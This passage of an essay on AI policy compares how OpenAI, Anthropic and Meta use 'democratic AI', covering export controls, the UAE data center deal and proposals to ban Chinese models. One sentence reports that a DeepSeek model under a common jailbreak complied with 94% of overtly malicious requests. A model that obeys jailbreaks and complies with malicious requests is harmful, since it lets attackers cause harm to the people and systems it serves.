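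The best reply to this argument is that public rules can limit companies' power as well as users' freedom. A rule that made a company open its training to inspectors, protect whistleblowers and pay for the harm it causes would reduce what the company could do unchecked, without taking AI away from anyone. Altman and Pachocki pointed out, though not about this dispute, that cars became broadly beneficial because society added seatbelts, crash tests, traffic laws and driving licences. Some of these rules restrict drivers and others restrict manufacturers, and few people think they gave a small elite control of the roads.

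OpenAI also proposed an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary, which would be a public restriction on the company. OpenAI's own plans therefore assume that such a restriction is compatible with distributing power broadly.

Defenders of the argument can answer that regulators are powerful too. The government gave Anthropic no detailed reasons for its June order, and companies spend heavily to influence the people who write the rules. A licensing system designed with the help of three large laboratories could easily protect them. Public bodies are also slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

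These are good reasons to care how a rule is made, who can appeal against it and whether it binds the largest companies first, but they do not show that having no rules would spread power better. Without rules, companies, including those that warn most loudly about concentrated power, would still decide the pace of development and what to release.

In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI asked the laboratories to pace development together. They described coordination as "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. A state cannot slow an international race by itself, which helps explain why legislators made the slightly surprising choice to ask companies to act, and voters can at least remove the people who made the request.

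### Who gains from each version

A definition that starts with access suits OpenAI, which can cite its own growth as evidence that it is spreading power. The definition also helps explain OpenAI's spending on data centers. The company's newer argument about competition came at a convenient time too. According to ThePrint, Anthropic's revenue was by then running at more than $65 billion a year, well ahead of OpenAI's, so a warning against one dominant company no longer applied mainly to OpenAI.

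Meta gains most from a definition that treats restriction as the danger, because it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, it can reach billions of people through its own apps, and quick releases with open weights reduce what its rivals can charge. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* describes the essay as a quiet jab at those two companies. Zuckerberg also claimed that most other laboratories were building AI for institutions while Meta built it for individuals, which is hard to accept of OpenAI because its best-known product is a free chatbot.

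Anthropic might gain from a slowdown that kept the leading companies in place while Anthropic was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf concluded that people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power", and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

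None of this shows that the arguments are false, since a company can gain from saying something true. Looking at what each company has given up is more useful. Anthropic has given outside evaluators access, delayed its own training and asked for a government power that could be used to block its models. OpenAI has slowed some of its training and asked for compulsory tests, but without a government power to block models. Zuckerberg has offered his board a role in approving safety criteria and the government an early look at Meta's models. Both offers would leave Meta free to release its models on its own schedule.

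## AI led by democratic states

In the fifth meaning of "democratizing AI", the word "democratic" describes the country that builds an AI system, not the people who use it or govern it. OpenAI calls such systems *democratic AI*. Its vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane, defined the phrase in a policy filing to the White House in March 2025. Lehane (2025) wanted AI "shaped by the democratic principles America has always stood for" and listed three:

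- a free market with fair competition
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, as long as they follow common-sense safety standards
- no government use of AI to amass power, control citizens or coerce other states

These are reasonable goals, but none of them gives the public a say in how a company builds or releases a model. GPT-4o could therefore count as democratic AI even though OpenAI kept its weights private, while DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, could not. Lehane objected that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available." By the standard Meta had used for its open models, R1 was more democratic than GPT-4o.

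This meaning is closest to the one based on fear of concentrated power, but its remedy is nearly the opposite. Altman's principles and Zuckerberg's essay call for spreading AI so widely that nobody dominates, whereas this meaning calls for one group of countries to stay well ahead of the rest, which requires keeping some technology from spreading.

### Altman's two futures

Altman made the case in a Washington Post article on 25 July 2024. According to Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, he wrote that either the United States and its allies would build a global AI that spread the benefits and opened access, or authoritarian governments would use AI to "cement and expand their power", and that "there is no third option". He warned that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they could force foreign companies to hand over user data, and could build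 new cyberweapons.

He asked for four things:

1. Strong security, so that an American-led coalition keeps its lead
2. Much more infrastructure, from data centers to power plants
3. A "commercial diplomacy policy" with rules on AI exports and foreign investment
4. New models for setting global norms, along the lines of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names

Only the last of these concerns how people govern AI. As evidence for the democratic side, Altman said the American political system had "empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs, and academics" to invent things. That is an advantage of free countries, but it doesn't show that voters will have a say over what the companies invent. GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* described an undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

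The claim that there is no third option is the weakest part of the argument. Governments might agree on limits, or several blocs might end up with similar AI. Altman had also been more flexible earlier. In February 2024 he told the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a monarchy, that the country could be the world's "regulatory sandbox", testing AI technologies and later leading on global rules (Newman, 2024, *Sam Altman says the UAE could become a ‘regulatory sandbox’ for AI*).

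In a 2024 Axios interview (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*), Altman complained that he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" from governments, and wanted both state governments and Washington to act more urgently. Eight months later, OpenAI asked the federal government to protect it from state laws.

### What OpenAI asked the White House for

OpenAI's Chris Lehane was responding to a public consultation on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, and Lehane wrote that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He connected nearly every request in the submission to China.

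| Subject | What OpenAI asked for | Why democratic AI needed it, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Exemption from state rules on the security of advanced models, for companies that join a voluntary federal partnership | States can enforce their laws on American companies more easily than on Chinese ones |
| Copyright | Continued freedom to train on copyrighted work as "fair use", and pressure on other countries not to restrict it | Chinese developers will use the material anyway |
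| Exports | More countries in the top tier for American chips, with no caps there, and a ban for China | Countries that build on American AI will adopt its freedoms |
| Infrastructure | Tax credits, loans, government purchase guarantees and faster permits, possibly with waivers from environmental review | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects backed by China |
| Government use | Faster approval of AI tools, and custom models trained on classified data | The US government should set an example |

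Lehane counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. He wrote that people's "freedom of intelligence" needed protection from both autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". OpenAI was therefore using the word "democratic" as a reason to overrule elected state legislators. Doing so could still be democratic, since Lehane noted that only Congress, which is also elected, could override the states. But the arrangement he proposed in place of state rules was "purely voluntary", so companies could have ended up with no binding rules on the security of their models.

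OpenAI later moved a long way from this. Its June 2026 agenda asks for mandatory federal evaluations and praises three state laws, but doesn't use the phrase "democratic AI" or mention export rules.

On copyright, Lehane argued that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use everything and American companies lost fair use. Meyer (2025) summed up the request in a headline, *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*. The argument is partly right, because a rule that binds only American companies costs them money and does little for a novelist whose books a Chinese laboratory has already copied. But the same reasoning would justify dropping any rule that Chinese companies ignore, including safety rules. Lehane also did not estimate the cost of paying authors, so it is hard to judge whether paying them would make American companies lose the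 race.

The export proposal is the most revealing. The Biden administration's *diffusion rule* of January 2025 had sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips many of them could buy. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers and change who was in them:

- **Tier I** would take American allies and countries that commit to "democratic AI principles" by using AI in ways that promote their citizens' freedoms.
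- **Tier II** would take only countries with a record of letting restricted chips or other American technology reach China and its allies.
- **Tier III** would be China and a few countries aligned with it, which could not have democratic AI at all.

An undemocratic country would thus belong in the top tier if it made the commitment, had no smuggling record and was not close to China. Lehane also described the plan in sales terms, comparing the "Total Addressable Market" (the world minus China and its few allies) with the countries that would prefer to buy American.

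### OpenAI for Countries

On 7 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) turned the export idea into a product. *OpenAI for Countries* offered governments help building data centers at home, a version of ChatGPT adapted to their language and culture, and a joint fund for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the data center project OpenAI had announced in January with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI wanted to start with ten projects, each in coordination with the US government.

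Lehane told Axios that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI (*OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, 2025). The next day, Altman told a Senate committee that "we want the whole world on the US stack", meaning everything from the chips up to services like ChatGPT. *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes both remarks. In June, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) made the same pitch to Europe and compared AI to the financial system that America and Europe had built together.

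OpenAI promised partners "sovereignty" over their data. A data center inside the country helps with that, but it doesn't necessarily give them control over the AI itself. Ten days after the launch, OpenAI published a security addendum promising to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America and to give nobody access to its models without its "direct approval". Sherwood News thought it problematic that the US government would in effect approve another country's "sovereign" AI project.

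The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models shows the risk of this dependence. A hospital in a partner country could keep all its records in the country and still lose access to the model it uses to read them. OpenAI had reduced this problem a little in August 2025, when it added the weaker but downloadable gpt-oss models to the program (OpenAI, *Open weights and AI for all*, 2025).

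Hendrix mainly objects that American democracy was itself in trouble, which made the US government an odd guarantor of democratic values. He quotes Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who thinks American technology companies are helping to unravel an international order based on law. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI has a gap whether or not Schaake is right about the Trump administration. The company's three principles are about conduct, so any country's government could break them, whereas the phrase "U.S.-built democratic AI" in its security addendum is about nationality. If an American government used AI to control its citizens, it would violate the principles, but the AI would still be U.S.-built.

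### Anthropic's filing and the case for a lead

Anthropic (2025) answered the same White House consultation on 6 March, a week before OpenAI. It shared the goal of American dominance in AI and asked for some of the same things, such as faster permits for energy projects and more government use of AI. But its security requests were mostly for more restrictions. Anthropic wanted the government to:

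- ban sales to China of the H20, a Nvidia chip that the existing controls allowed
- require high-risk countries to sign an anti-smuggling agreement before hosting more than 50,000 American chips
- reduce the size of orders that could go through without review, then about 1,700 H100 chips, or $40 million
- restrict exports of certain model weights
- build up its own capacity to test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons

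It asked for nothing on copyright or state laws. That doesn't mean Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI, since it would gain from the same exemptions. In April, Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) also asked the government to keep and strengthen the diffusion rule. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May.

Amodei had given the reasoning behind this in January 2025, a week after R1 appeared. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued roughly as follows:

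1. Building AI that is smarter than almost everyone at almost everything will take millions of chips, and will probably happen in 2026 or 2027.
2. Several American companies will have that many chips.
3. China can't yet make chips that compete, so it will have enough only if it can get American ones.
4. If it gets them, both countries will have such AI, and China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and pull ahead.
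5. If it doesn't, the United States and its allies will lead for a while, and might make the lead last by using AI to build better AI.
6. Governments should therefore enforce the controls strictly.

He added that the aim was to prevent military dominance, and that people in China should also benefit from AI in science and medicine.

The third step has gone worse than Amodei hoped. He estimated then that DeepSeek's earlier model, V3, was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He expected that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models for only a short time. Raschka estimated that in December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model trailed the best public American ones by only about three months. The two estimates use different measures, but the gap does not seem to have widened as Amodei expected.

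Anthropic's *2028* (2026) attributes this to evasion of export controls. It cites federal charges over $2.5 billion worth of servers diverted to China, and a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which the law doesn't cover. It also blames distillation, which it says Chinese laboratories carry out through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic thinks closing these routes could give democracies a lead of 12 to 24 months.

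Anthropic may be right that controls on American chips hold back Chinese AI, but the claim is hard to test because the company counts it as a success for the controls when Chinese models lag and blames loopholes when they catch up. The best evidence that chips matter comes from Chinese executives, one of whom Anthropic quotes as calling the effect of American chips on China's AI "huge, really huge".

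Anthropic's other reason for wanting a US lead over China is safety. It argues that if the two countries are level, companies will rush out new models and governments will hesitate to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model under a common jailbreak complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. A lead would give companies and governments room to be careful but would not make them careful, and American companies also race each other.

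### Who counts as a threat

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI second among the groups he fears might use AI to seize or abuse power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, undemocratic countries with large data centers third, and AI companies, including by implication his own, fourth. He compares arming democracies to an immune system, which protects the body and sometimes attacks it. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", which rules out mass propaganda and mass surveillance of their own citizens.

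Current Affairs called Amodei's outlook a shockingly simplistic contest between good democracies and bad autocracies. That description misses the ranking, but the magazine also fairly objects that he hands powerful AI to the American military while explaining how dangerous such power is. When he set limits on military use, over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the defense secretary said he would blacklist Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to Gizmodo.

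The physicist Max Tegmark objects more broadly that the "entente", Amodei's name for a coalition of democracies, is against America's own security interests, whatever one's politics. One worry about any race to build the strongest AI is that if nobody can control it, it matters less which country builds it first. Amodei partly accepted this in September 2026, when he asked companies to slow down and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

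In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI writes that "accountable democratic institutions" should settle how governments use AI. On paper, this is more democratic than Amodei's position on limits because it defers more to elected governments, but it protects people less if those institutions fail.

### Where the remedies differ

Both companies want to keep advanced chips out of China. They disagree mostly about everybody in between, and about rules at home.

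| Question | OpenAI (March 2025) | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for China | Keep the ban, perhaps extend it | Extend it, and pay for better enforcement |
| Chips for other countries | Promote most to the top tier and remove caps there | Keep the caps, with agreements and reviews against smuggling |
| Model weights | Light controls, if any, that help American models spread | Restrict exports of certain weights |
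| Safety tests | Voluntary, with legal protection in return | Compulsory if there is evidence of critical risk (2025), then for all sufficiently capable models (2026) |
| Copyright and state laws | Keep fair use, override state rules on advanced models | No request |

The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI narrowed in 2026. Anthropic's *2028* also asks the government to promote American AI abroad, on the grounds that "locking in trusted American infrastructure now" would keep Chinese suppliers out. This is very similar to Altman's idea of a US stack. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei mocks a similar phrase, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the casings. However, he is discussing sales to China, which OpenAI also opposed.

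Each company would benefit from the remedy it proposed. OpenAI was looking for countries to build in and needed chips to be shipped to them. Chinese laboratories were copying Anthropic's models, and Anthropic wanted them to stop. In Anthropic's ideal 2028, "a small number of AI labs" are at the frontier, all of them American. Readers who worry about concentrated power may find this scenario less reassuring than Anthropic does.

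### The Emirates as a partner

On 22 May 2025, OpenAI announced the first partnership of its program to spread democratic AI, with the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The project's partners included the Emirati company G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The UAE would also invest in Stargate sites in the United States. OpenAI wrote that the program was "rooted in democratic values".

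MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* reports that Freedom House and Human Rights Watch rate the UAE among the worst countries in the world for political rights, citing arbitrary detention, repression of dissent and the lack of independent media.

The fairest test is OpenAI's own principles, the third of which rules out government use of AI to control citizens. In the announcement, OpenAI said it would help the UAE use its tools in government, energy, healthcare and other sectors, but did not mention any promise by the UAE about surveillance or free speech. Lehane's filing had also suggested that data centers in top-tier countries should not support military or intelligence missions for "human rights violators". That condition might exclude the UAE if Human Rights Watch is right about its human rights record.

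The companies and the Emirati government replied mostly by appealing to independence and security. In Fortune (2025), OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said that "infrastructure is destiny" and that the program would help countries determine their own future. Lehane described the project as a chance to innovate within "democratic rails" (Fox Business, *Trump enlists OpenAI to help launch first installment of Stargate Project*). The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, promised "safe, secure and broadly beneficial AI" (*Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, 2025).

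The deal has a decent defence, better than any of these, but it is about American influence and wider use, and it would work equally well if nobody had called the project democratic. The UAE was going to buy AI from someone, and OpenAI can cut off a ministry that uses ChatGPT to track dissidents, which no company can do to a ministry running a downloaded Chinese model. Ordinary residents also gain, because OpenAI said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that everyone would get the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't say that.

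The Preamble's *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* asks whether the adapted version of ChatGPT will discuss political dissent or women's rights the same way in every country. OpenAI linked to localization principles in February 2026, nine months after it launched the program.

Anthropic had warned about this kind of project before OpenAI announced it. Its March filing said that some authoritarian regimes were courting American AI companies with cheap energy, and cited two articles about data centers in the Middle East in a footnote. Anthropic feared theft of the models, and disruption or coercion by the host country. Amodei later added that a government could seize the data center and run the AI for its own ends. He ranks this well below the danger from China, because running a model doesn't give a country the ability to build a better one. OpenAI's promise to keep its most advanced infrastructure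 in America reduces the same risk.

According to Gizmodo, OpenAI doesn't serve Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. All seven are on bad terms with the United States, while the UAE, effectively an absolute monarchy, got a data center. OpenAI may have good legal and security reasons for each exclusion, but friendship with the United States, rather than democracy, is the rule that best fits the list. It leaves more than a billion people in China, who have no vote on their government's AI policy, without the access that OpenAI calls democratization elsewhere.

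### Chinese models on American computers

If "democratic AI" means AI from democracies, banning Chinese models seems like a natural next step. In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering such a ban. Chow (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the expected restrictions would address both security risks and the growing popularity of Chinese models, which are quite different aims.

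That same month, Stan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* that Altman was still describing a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments. Yet OpenAI signed the open letter against premature restrictions, and Anthropic also opposed a ban.

Amodei's reason follows from his case for a lead. In his reply for Anthropic, he wrote that his main fear was an authoritarian government with stronger AI than America's, and that whether American businesses used Chinese models was "irrelevant" to this. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent that, but limiting China's supply of chips might.

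Lehane's 2025 warnings about DeepSeek show that a ban on every Chinese model would have little to do with democracy. He wrote that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over user data. This is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, but a company that runs R1 on its own machines sends DeepSeek no data. He also feared that the Chinese government might make DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm. That danger remains when a company runs the model itself, and it justifies testing the models before power stations use them. At the time, Lehane proposed something narrower than a full ban, suggesting that data centers in top-tier countries might have to exclude Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks.

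Meta drew the opposite conclusion from the same contest. In its own filing to the Action Plan consultation, quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta asked for the freedom to publish weights. It argued that export controls on open models would let DeepSeek set the world's standard, "embedding authoritarian values in the global tech ecosystem". Platformer pointed out that researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military, so publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily spread the values of its home country.

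Within two weeks in March 2025, three American companies told the White House that America must beat China in AI. Anthropic concluded that the government should restrict the export of some weights, Meta concluded that the government should not restrict open weights, and OpenAI concluded that the country needed both open and closed models.
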